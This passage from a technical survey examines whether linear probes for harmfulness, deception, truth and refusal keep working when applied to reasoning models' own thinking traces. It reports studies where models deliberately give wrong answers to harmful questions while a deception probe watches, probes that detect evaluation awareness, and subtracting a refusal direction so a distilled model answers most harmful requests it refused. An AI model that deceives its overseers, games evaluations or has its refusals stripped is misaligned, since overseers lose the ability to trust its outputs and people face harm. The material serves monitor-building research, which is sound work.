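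Both of these sets contain only harmful prompts, so the figures are hit rates at a fixed threshold. A shift in scores could lower them even if the classifiers didn't rely on a shortcut. But one classifier for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset and only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A shift that affected both sets equally couldn't produce this result if harmful prompts still generally scored higher than harmless ones.

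Wang, Wei and colleagues next tested the effect of wording. They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The researchers conclude that the classifiers had learned instructional phrasing. That is plausible, but the classifiers in the first experiment had also labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so they may have labelled the paraphrases harmless just because they were unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would separate these explanations.

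The classifiers also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When asked directly, though, the models themselves classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly. The pattern also held for base models, with near-perfect accuracy on familiar data but hit rates of 33% to 47% on AdvBench.

#### Text-only baselines

Training a classifier on the words alone is an easy way to check for this problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues used naive Bayes, which combines counts of words and short word sequences, and reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on the familiar data. This means that the probe's own score on that data isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond the words, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on them. How far probes outperform text-only classifiers depends on the test set and the concept. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the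 best text-only classifier on XSTest, but their lead was as small as 0.03 AUC on OR-Bench. Lee and Kondor found that word counts gave AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak attempts, but were 13 points behind the activations for sentiment.

For a reused probe, the tester should also freeze the baseline, fitting it on the same short texts and applying it unchanged to the same traces. If the baseline's scores correlate strongly with the probe's among harmless traces, the same words probably cause both sets of false alarms.

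The baseline also has to get as much text as the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a word-based classifier modestly before a model had reasoned and substantially afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, while the later probes used activations from after the reasoning trace, so the wider margin could come from words in the trace. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* tested word counts and probes on the same passages of reasoning. Word counts identified the type of reasoning step with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85, depending on the model, and probes with 0.90 to 0.94.

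The same study also compared passages to separate the effect of wording from the effect of function. For each passage, the researchers found a second with similar words but a different type of step, and a third with different words but the same type. For all eight types of step, the frozen probe's score for the first passage was typically closer to its score for the third than to its score for the second. This test also suits a harmful-request probe, using harmful and harmless traces that share most of their vocabulary.

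Some probes fitted on very short text still work when the surface form of the text changes. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) built probes for people and US states by taking the activation at the end of a name, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracting the activations for random words. In traces that a model had written in an encoded form, the activations were most similar to a probe where the encoded text discussed that person or state, especially in the middle layers. This is only mildly encouraging for harmfulness probes, because harmfulness is a much less concrete concept than a named person.

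### What authorship can change

A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens so far, so they are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model is writing a trace or later processing it after the same prompt. Who wrote a text can therefore affect a probe's output only through which tokens the text contains. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it gave a high probability, while text by a person or another model contains more tokens it would rarely have chosen.

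That difference can affect a probe's performance even when the meaning stays the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truth probes on reworded statements and found that their AUC fell steadily as the statements became less probable under the model. The rewording also moved the statements away from the phrasing the probes were fitted on, so the effect of low probability alone is unclear.

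Some models also represent authorship more explicitly. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a direction in that chat model related to whether it claims a text as its own. With suitable settings, adding the direction made the model claim every text, including human-written ones, and subtracting it made the model deny them all. The base model could not tell its own text from others'. So activations in a chat or reasoning model may include an authorship shift that was absent from the base-model activations used to fit the probe. A test that runs traces only through the base model could miss this shift.

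*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on self-recognition as mixed across models and prompts. Its own experiments suggest one mechanism, in which a model compares the text in its turn with its earlier activations to distinguish output it intended from words that someone else inserted.

#### Prompts and generated text

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared activations on prompts with those on a model's own text. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured how well its activations grouped the captions by the similarity of the corresponding images, using a vision model to compare the images. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (a perfect match), the activations scored 0.410 when averaged over 128 generated tokens, against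 0.184 for the prompt tokens.

The gain can't be credited to authorship alone, because the generated text also adds facts about the place in the caption and describes that place. The measure compares the whole arrangement of examples rather than measuring a probe's AUC, so a direction for one concept could be equally readable in both kinds of text.

Their author swap is more informative. Qwen3-14B and a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, each wrote text for the captions, and each then processed both sets. When Qwen3 processed its own text, the agreement between its activations and the images rose in recognisable phases, for instance when it began to recall facts. These phases disappeared when OLMo3 processed the same text. Averaging Qwen3's activations over more of OLMo3's text first raised agreement and then lowered it, possibly because of errors in the text, such as placing a Dublin power station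 in Ontario. But OLMo3's activations agreed with the images better on Qwen3's text than on its own. Good content could outweigh any advantage of self-written text, at least for this pair of models and 128 tokens of text.

### A deception probe fitted on short facts

A lie-detection experiment directly tests whether a probe fitted on short, off-policy text works on self-written traces. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) fitted its probes on 306 pairs built from true facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." Each pair combined the same fact with two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on activations from all but the last five tokens of the fact. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's scores over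 every token of the trace and the answer.

The probe was fitted in the reasoning model it monitored, so only the text changed. In the four-cell design, this is a move from cell B to cell D without changing the model.

To get labels that could be checked, the researchers used mathematics problems rewritten around crimes such as smuggling. They kept problems whose harmless versions a model could solve, then told the model to give deliberately wrong answers to harmful questions. The model sometimes complied and sometimes solved the problem correctly anyway. The table shows how well the probe separated these two cases. F1 combines the share of dishonest answers that a detector catches with the share of the answers it flags that are dishonest. The last column is for GPT-5, which read the trace and the answer as text.

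| Model | Correct / dishonest answers | Probe AUC | Probe F1 | GPT-5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 165 / 4 | 0.63 | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 168 / 4 | 0.77 | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 153 / 18 | 0.82 | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 143 / 27 | 0.94 | 73% | 74% |
| QwQ-32B | 85 / 85 | 0.96 | 96% | 96% |
| Nemotron-7B | 147 / 11 | 0.59 | 27% | 17% |
| Nemotron-14B | 143 / 17 | 0.66 | 32% | 46% |
| Nemotron-32B | 106 / 52 | 0.89 | 80% | 87% |

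The probe transferred well in the three 32-billion-parameter models. For QwQ-32B, it missed one of the 85 dishonest answers and flagged seven of the 85 correct ones. The lower F1 for Qwen3-32B mostly reflects how rarely that model answered dishonestly, since the two AUCs are close. The AUCs were lower in the smaller models, although four dishonest answers are too few to conclude much about Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

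These results are somewhat optimistic because, for each model, the researchers chose the layer with the best F1 on these same problems at a threshold of zero. That favours layers where the change of text happens not to move the scores past the threshold, so we can't tell whether a layer chosen on short text would have worked. With the layers fixed, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of fake answers to plainly harmful requests and at most 4.8% of responses to ordinary ones, but those two groups differ in subject as well as honesty.

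The probe may also be detecting the instruction to be dishonest rather than the dishonest state, because the two always occur together in the training pairs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises a related problem for truth probes and recommends fitting them on both compliant and deceptive contexts when labelled deceptive examples exist. The deception researchers therefore fine-tuned QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without being instructed to. The probe still separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.97, so the instruction can't be its only cue. But it may be relying on the words of the trace, since the models often wrote that they planned to mislead, and GPT-5 did about as well from the text alone.

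A second fine-tuned model, based on Qwen3-32B, often planned a wrong answer in its trace and then gave the correct one. The probe flagged these responses too. The researchers count this as a failure because they labelled each response by its final answer, but a probe meant to detect intent to deceive might be right to flag them.

### Rewriting text and swapping authors

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) is a good model for a rewriting test. To detect whether a model is being evaluated, researchers usually fit probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. Devbunova fitted one this way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone had almost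 no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone.

The same design works for the harmful-request probe. Another model rewrites each of the 450 XSTest prompts as a short passage of thinking. For example, the question about the Python process might begin "Okay, the user wants to kill a Python process. Let me think." The label stays the same, and a length limit for the rewriter keeps the length the same too. A second rewrite in plain style serves as a control, because rewording alone can break a probe. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction's AUC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, and replacing individual words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The effect of trace style is therefore how much further the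 probe's performance drops on the thinking-style rewrites than on the plain ones.

Rewriting models also add text they weren't asked for. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, and before Devbunova removed these cases, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. For harmful requests, the most likely addition is a remark that the request is dangerous, which would let the probe get the label from the remark. Running a text-only classifier on the rewritten prompts can help catch this.

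The reverse test rewrites traces as plain prose that keeps the steps and their order but drops restarts, hesitation and remarks such as "wait". If the probe's performance recovers, style was hurting it. Otherwise, the content or the authorship is a more likely cause, since the rewriter is also a new author. The tested model can do the rewriting itself to keep the text closer to its own, but the result still isn't strictly on-policy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) makes the same point about responses produced with special prompts and then filtered.

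The texts in every comparison need to be matched for length. In Devbunova's data, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user prompt had 113. Devbunova removed most of that difference by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drawing equal numbers of user prompts from each, which left 1,076 examples of each kind. With traces, it is simpler to take excerpts of the same length as the rewritten prompts.

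Swapping authors takes two reasoning models, M and N. Each writes traces for the same requests, and each reads both sets, with its own probe. If d′(M, N) is the separation when M reads N's traces, the average advantage of reading self-written text is

[d′(M, M) + d′(N, N) − d′(M, N) − d′(N, M)] / 2

Averaging over both models cancels out differences in how clear their traces are and how good their probes are. It doesn't remove the effect of familiar style, because each model's own traces are also in its usual style. Rewriting both sets of traces in one plain style and repeating the swap shows how much of the advantage of self-written text remains without the obvious style differences.

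## Checking whether the score keeps its meaning along the trace

Length, style and authorship can all change a probe's scores even when the model encodes the concept the same way. The remaining explanation for a change in scores is that the context changes the encoding itself, even though the weights stay fixed. The replayed conversations of Lampinen and colleagues are the clearest example of this, and their method for measuring the change also works for traces.

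### A margin that cancels shifts

Lampinen and colleagues scored every yes/no question with both possible answers. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

The offset b cancels in this difference, and so does any vector that the conversation adds to both activations. An increase in the scores of all "Yes" answers cancels in the sum, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half of the questions. A uniform shift therefore can't make the margin negative. The conversation about consciousness shifted all answers towards the non-factual side, and it also reversed the order for questions about consciousness, so that the factual answers scored below the non-factual ones.

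The stable margin on general questions is evidence against length as the cause, and so are the results of three other experiments. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, even though the text kept getting longer. After the conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model calls itself a god, one extra exchange of self-criticism moved the margin part of the way back. The margin changed much less after science-fiction stories, which the conversation openly presents as fiction.

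The model's own answers changed along with the scores. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

This fits the role-play explanation. The second row is a reason for caution with control questions, because a question that looks unrelated to the conversation may still involve the role the model is playing.

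The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3-14B reversed when a prompt told it to answer everything in reverse, but Lampinen and colleagues couldn't run the consciousness test on it because the model answered those questions at chance even without a conversation.

No published work appears to have repeated these experiments on reasoning traces, and the result is hard to predict. A supposition such as "suppose the number is prime" is explicitly hypothetical, much as the stories were openly fictional, which suggests a small effect. But when a trace contains arguments for one option and then for another, it is more like the scripted argument, where the effect was large.

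### Opposite directions in late layers

Lampinen and colleagues did not fit a new direction inside the changed context, but Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did so for a simpler change of context in *Representations in Motion*. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie, and for each instruction took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, orthogonal in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in the late layers. Linear classifiers fitted separately under each instruction told true statements from false ones with high accuracy, so the activations still contained that information.

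The same thing happened when the model was told to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint. The researchers kept only the trials in which the model followed the instructions.

This suggests that a truth probe from a late layer could fail on lying prompts while one from an earlier layer keeps working. Lampinen and colleagues found no such safe layers. In Gemma, the reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model. Perhaps a model told to lie must first retrieve the truth, while a model playing a role doesn't have to. The difference could also come from the models or the tokens used. Either way, a layer chosen on short text may be the wrong one for a trace, and saving activations from several layers adds little overhead.

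A complete reversal of the probe's direction is easy to spot, because the AUC falls far below 0.5. If the direction reverses in only some share of the examples in each class, and the scores otherwise keep their distribution, the AUC falls just as it would if the same share of labels were wrong. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 drops to 0.71 when a quarter of the examples reverse. We can't tell a changed encoding from bad labels by the AUC alone, so we should check the labels first.

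### Labels inside a trace

A single label for a trace has to fit every token in it. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace from *Reasoning Theater*, the model is asked what a line of Python 3 prints, but it starts by applying the rules of Python 2. During this stretch, the confidence in option B of a probe for the model's final answer rises to about 90%. At step 38 the model identifies the difference between the two versions and changes its answer. If the tester labels this trace by its final answer, the first 37 steps are labelled with an answer the model didn't yet favour.

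Truth labels have the same problem within a single sentence. A trace may state a false claim to test it, derive a contradiction, reject the claim and finish with a correct answer. At least four labels could apply to the claim's tokens.

| Label | What it describes | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | whether the claim is true, or the passage harmful | check each sentence |
| Stance | whether the trace asserts, tests or rejects the claim | annotate each step in context |
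| Current answer | what the model would answer if it stopped here | cut the trace and make the model answer |
| Outcome | whether the final answer is correct, or a refusal | check the final answer |

Outcome labels are the easiest to get, but early in a trace they describe an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed traces from different points and sampled new continuations. At least one continuation reached the correct answer in 62.9% of cases when they restarted from the first fifth of a trace, compared with 24.9% from the last fifth. So in many failed traces, the early tokens belong to reasoning that could still have succeeded.

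They also fitted linear probes to outcome labels, using the activations of single attention heads. Accuracy was about 55% when they cut the traces at arbitrary tokens and more than 69% in several heads when they cut at the ends of sentences. It reached about 78% when they grouped similar sentences and fitted a separate probe for each group. This is consistent with an encoding that varies with the kind of reasoning step, but the gain could have other causes. Several probes can fit the data more closely than one, and if most sentences in a group come from successful traces, its probe can gain accuracy by predicting "correct" more often.

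Labeling each step avoids much of this trouble. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) pairs the activation at the end of each step with a fact about that step, such as the number of brackets still open in a bracket-matching puzzle. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of course only when there is both a verbal cue of reconsideration and a real revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. A "wait" after which the model carries on as before does not count.

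The last step of the trace and the final answer also need separate labels, because a trace can reach the right conclusion and the model can still give a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) records whether both the last step and the answer are right when models are under adversarial pressure.

A model doesn't always express its internal states in text that can be annotated. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The First Impression Problem* that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads the question and may never write it down. An annotator would mark those first steps as undecided.

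### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Forced answering can reveal such a guess. *Reasoning Theater* cut a trace after a given step, closed the thinking block, wrote the start of the answer and read the model's probabilities for options A to D. The paper compared this with two other methods. An attention probe, trained on randomly shortened traces, predicted the final answer from all activations up to the cut. A second language model read the partial text and either named the answer the trace was leading to or declined to name one.

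On held-out questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions. The best linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, so the real probe's accuracy doesn't come from computing the answers itself.

How accuracy changed along the trace depended on the questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers did well from the first step, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began low and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the text reader's accuracy differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between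 the two benchmarks.

A probe score that changes along the trace may be correct, because on a hard question the model is still working towards its answer and a probe for that answer should give an uncertain score. It is fairer to compare the score with the answer the model gives when forced to answer at that point than with its final answer.

The MMLU probes, applied unchanged to GPQA, averaged 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. When DeepSeek-R1's probe and its forced answers disagreed, the forced answers were right only slightly more often, so much of the drop from 88.0% probably occurred because the model hadn't reached an answer yet. For GPT-OSS, the forced answers had a clearer advantage, and the researchers suspect the probe transferred poorly.

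They also fine-tuned the probes on about 20 GPQA questions, which raised accuracy by 0.01 and 0.21 points. These small gains are only weak evidence that the MMLU weights were already as good as they could be. At the learning rate they used, DeepSeek-R1 probes trained from scratch on thousands of MMLU questions had stayed at chance, so 20 questions could hardly have moved the weights. The probes had also been trained on traces from the start, so their transfer covers a change of subject and difficulty but not the step from short text to traces.

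Forced answers are also a better guide than words like "wait" to when a model changes its answer. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, changes of direction were about half as frequent where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step) as in the other traces (0.045). Within a trace, though, written reconsiderations tended to follow jumps in the probe's confidence for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but not on GPQA, and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the jump and the reconsideration.

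Forced answers also have errors. For the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, they became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Forcing an answer ends the model's thinking more abruptly than the model usually would, and the unfamiliar text may disturb the answer.

### Steering as a check on meaning

Steering addresses the question through the model's behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple α of a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its output changes. If the model acts on the concept through that direction, adding the same multiple should have the same effect early and late in a text.

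Lampinen and colleagues found a case where a direction didn't keep its meaning. Pushing Gemma's activations along this direction just before its answer usually made it say "Yes" more often. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made it say "No" more often to questions on that topic. The push kept its usual effect after the conversation about consciousness, so a successful check in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another. This direction comes from the token before the answer, so the result doesn't directly test the direction used to compute the margins.

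#### A direction that steers one model and not its sibling

Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied questions with a lure, a wrong answer made tempting by a known human bias, such as ignoring how common something is. They fitted linear probes on activations from before the model began to write, then steered along the probe direction on the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of lured answers fell steadily from 69% at steering strength α = −5 to 31% at α = +5 (37.5 points before rounding). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The share never varied by more than 5.0 points and showed no steady trend, although a linear probe could still detect the distinction.

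So a probe can succeed on a model even when steering along the same direction fails to control it. This may not matter for a monitor, because its scores can correlate with the label even if the direction doesn't affect the model's behavior. But Liu and Sreedhar's result shows that successful steering in the chat model is not evidence that the direction plays the same role in the reasoning model.

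The failure doesn't show that the direction changed its meaning. A push of fixed size is weaker in a model whose activations have larger norms, and Liu and Sreedhar leave open that a calibrated push, or one that changes during the trace, would work. They also pushed near the final answer and again saw no effect, but that push had hardly changed the model's output probabilities on the prompt, so it may have been too small. The comparison also isn't a before and after, because the two models were derived separately from Llama-3.1-8B.

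Two of Liu and Sreedhar's side results bear more directly on encoding. A linear classifier could separate the classes better at some points in the trace than at others. In Qwen3-8B, what they fitted before the first written token with thinking on did not transfer to thinking off, although the weights were the same. They present both results as diagnostics and draw no conclusion about stages of reasoning. The thinking switch also changes the tokens right before the position they read, which alone could cause the second result.

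#### Refusal with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) varied the trace itself. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and estimated a refusal direction from average activations on other harmful and harmless requests. They then subtracted this direction at one layer, at every token.

| Steering | Trace | Requests answered |
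|---|---|---|
| none | original | 0% |
| direction from the end of the request | original, held fixed | 39% |
| direction from the end of the trace | original, held fixed | 43% |
| direction from the end of the request | removed | 70% |
| direction from the end of the request | written anew under steering | 94% |
| none | the trace written under steering | 48% |

The same push worked on 39% of requests when the model could still attend to its original trace, and on 94% when it could write a new one. The new trace worked on 48% without any push. The classifier used for these figures agreed with human judgement on 86% of a small sample, so the gap between 39% and 43% is not meaningful, but the larger gaps are too big to be explained by that kind of error.

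A refusal probe at the end of the prompt therefore measures only part of what decides the outcome. If its score changes during the trace, that may correctly reflect a real change in the model's tendency to refuse. The weak effect with a fixed trace can also be explained without a change in the direction's meaning, since the old text argues for refusal and the model can still attend to it. Yang, Meier and colleagues didn't score the traces with a probe, and they tested only one distilled model, so we still don't know whether the direction measures refusal correctly at step 50.

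#### When steering succeeds

Changing a model's behavior by pushing its activations along a direction is only limited evidence that a probe reads that direction, because other directions may work just as well. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found several distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well.

Steering can also act on particular words instead of the concept they express. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined steering that seemed to stop models from overlooking contradictions. In late layers, the steering mainly raised the probability of the desired answer word, and adding a constant to that word's output score had the same effect. Accuracy on entailment fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. A steering check on a probe should therefore include a task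 that the steering ought not to affect, along with a random direction of the same length.

### A depth test for a reused probe

The most direct check is to repeat the margin measurement on traces. The tester prepares a fixed set of short test items with known labels, none from the probe's training set, and inserts them at several depths in the trace. For the harmful-request probe, half of the items could be ordinary XSTest pairs, and the other half should concern the subject of the trace. If the trace is about medicines, one item might ask for a safe dose and its partner for a lethal one.

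The procedure runs as follows.

1. Cut each trace at the end of a step, at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length. Also cut at fixed token counts, so that depth doesn't just stand for the length of the trace.
2. Append one item, record its score with the frozen probe, and discard it before adding the next. The stored activations of the trace can be reused for every item.
3. Use the same introductory phrase at every depth, including 0%. Inserting a question can itself change the model's role, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so try two placements: inside the thinking block, and as a new user message after it.
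4. At each depth, compute the average score of the harmful items, s⁺, and of the harmless items, s⁻. A change in (s⁺ + s⁻)/2 is a shift. A change in s⁺ − s⁻, relative to the spread within each class, means that the probe's class separation has changed.

With 100 traces, six depths, 40 pairs and 30 tokens for each of the two items in a pair, the test adds about 1.4 million tokens, which an 8-billion-parameter model can process with little compute.

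| Separation on unrelated items | Separation on the trace's subject | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds, but both averages move | the scores have shifted and the old weights still work |
| holds | shrinks or reverses | the trace has changed how the model encodes its subject |
| shrinks | shrinks | depth or the thinking format affects the encoding in general |
| holds | holds, but the probe fails on the trace's own tokens | wrong labels, or tokens where the concept isn't readable |

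Where the separation shrinks, the tester should fit a new probe on the items at that depth, holding out whole traces and whole pairs. If the new probe separates them well, the concept is still there but w no longer matches it. The tester can then run the items through both models of the four-cell test. If the base model has the same problem on the same traces, reasoning training didn't create it.

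Inserted items test the effect of context, but a monitor has to score the trace's own tokens, so these need labels too. It's enough to split a sample of traces at paragraph breaks and have two people label the content and stance of each step. Forcing the model to answer at each step supplies the label for its current answer. The probe's scores at the ends of steps can then be used to plot a separate curve for each label. Each AUC should compare only steps at similar depths in the trace, because a late correction and an early guess differ in more than whether they're true. Steps around a change of answer should be grouped separately, since annotators will disagree about them most.

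For a truth probe, the most informative steps are those where the truth of a claim and the model's current answer disagree. If the model's reasoning leads to a false answer and the probe's score for that false claim rises, the probe is tracking what the model would answer. Such a probe may still help predict the model's answers, but it would not help catch its mistakes.

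## Choosing a repair, and what its success shows

A probe that fails on traces can be repaired in at least six ways. A successful repair is also evidence about what caused the failure, though usually weaker evidence than it seems. The table lists the repairs in order of effort, from changing one number to collecting labelled traces from every new model. As before, B is the reasoning model on short text, C is the base model reading traces, and D is the reasoning model on its own traces.

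| Repair | Data needed | Steps | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | harmless traces, plus some harmful ones to measure misses | score the traces with the old probe; set the threshold at the chosen false-alarm rate | the scores shifted but the ranking held | whether length, style or new weights shifted them |
| Subtract the mean activation of traces | harmless traces, grouped by position or subject | compute each group's mean; subtract it; add back the mean of the short texts | the shift differs between groups | what causes the shift |
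| Change the pooling | labelled traces | save every token's score; compare pooling rules on the same scores | some tokens still carry a readable signal | whether the other tokens only diluted it or encode the concept differently |
| Re-express the probe in the new model's activations | unlabelled text run through both models, or about ten example texts | fit a linear map, or recompute the examples; build new weights | the concept survived in new coordinates | any effect of the traces, if the texts are short |
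| Refit on traces read by the base model | labelled traces | fit in C; apply unchanged in D | the text caused most of the failure | whether the text shifted the scores or changed the encoding |
| Refit on the reasoning model's own traces | labelled traces from each new model | fit and test in D, on separate requests | D contains a linear signal for the label | whether the model, the text or a poor first fit was at fault |

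This order assumes that labeling takes the most effort. When the labels describe the request, the two refits take little work beyond running the models. The order is still useful because a successful threshold reset rules out more explanations than a successful refit does.

### Thresholds and means

To allow 5% false alarms, the tester sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the harmless traces' scores. That threshold depends heavily on which harmless traces the tester uses. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but a far larger share of harmless prompts that sound alarming. A threshold set on traces about cooking may therefore produce many false alarms on traces about chemistry.

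Subtracting the average trace activation m may look like a stronger repair, but for a linear probe it only moves the threshold:

w·(x − m) + b = (w·x + b) − w·m

The ranking can improve only if different groups have different means, such as early and late tokens, or mathematics and medicine.

The mean also depends on the share p of traces that are harmful. It contains an extra pδ, so subtracting it lowers every score by an extra p(w·δ). A correction computed on a half-harmful test set will therefore be wrong for ordinary traffic. Computing the mean from only harmless traces avoids this. Subtracting each trace's own mean removes too much, because under mean pooling every trace then scores exactly b.

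### Probing by Analogy

If the frozen probe already fails in B, the model may still represent the concept, but in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor handled such a change between unrelated models by fitting a linear map. *Task Matrices* (2025) fits maps from a base model's activations to those of a fine-tuned version, minimising the distance between the mapped and actual activations instead of a classification error. A full map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces requires estimating almost 17 million entries.

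In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed need far fewer numbers. They write the probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, and report that it still performs as well on its task:

w ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀

Each x is the activation for one token of a known text. To move the probe, the tester runs the same texts through the new model and combines the new activations using the old weights a₁ to a₁₀. With only two texts, for example, w might be the activation at the end of "How can I kill a person?" minus the activation at the end of "How can I kill a Python process?" The moved probe is the same difference, computed in the new model.

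*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes an earlier method for finding such a sum. The method builds a dictionary of activations, each labeled with its text and token. An algorithm called matching pursuit then picks the entry that correlates most strongly with the target vector, subtracts the target's projection onto that entry, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. Because the entries are labeled, anyone can rebuild the dictionary for another model by running the same text through it.

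Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as invariant to affine transformations, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. Recomputing the examples does not guarantee this invariance by itself. If the new activations are Mx + c, recomputing changes the direction w to Mw plus c times the sum of the weights. The second term disappears if the weights sum to zero, but the dot product of Mw and Mx equals w·x for every x only if M is a rotation or reflection.

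The tester can handle any invertible M by using the covariance matrices of the activations, Σ in the old model and Σ′ in the new one. The tester decomposes Σw instead of w, recomputes that sum in the new model, and multiplies the result by the inverse of Σ′. Because Σ′ = MΣMᵀ, this gives (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, the weights that preserve every difference between scores. Estimating Σ′ takes thousands of activations, but they need no labels.

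Σw is also more stable than w. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of w was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 0.99 for Σw and for the difference between class means.

Leask and Al Moubayed find that, in some cases, simple transformations of parts of the activation space partly explain why a base model's probe does poorly on a fine-tuned version. They also conclude that the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate. The method is therefore worth trying when a probe fails in B, but it may recover only part of the loss, and it can't correct for long text if all ten examples are short. The same method could move a probe fitted on traces, using tokens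 from inside traces as the examples.

### What a successful refit leaves open

A refit that works in D does not show that training moved the concept direction, because refitted weights can change direction even when δ stays the same. Versions of one probe differed by 35° (a cosine of 0.82), even though the model was the same and the training questions mostly overlapped.

The covariance-weighted cosine compares old and new weights better than the plain cosine does. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the activations had 8,192 coordinates but effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions, so much of the plain cosine came from weights that hardly affected any score.

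Better probe weights can also improve results when the model hasn't changed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets outside their training data. Restricting the activations to a few principal components (the main directions of variation in the training data) made the probes almost as good as ones trained on the test datasets. The original training data therefore contained most of what the probes needed. Choosing the components without test labels is harder. A language model closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another when it chose components by reading the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one.

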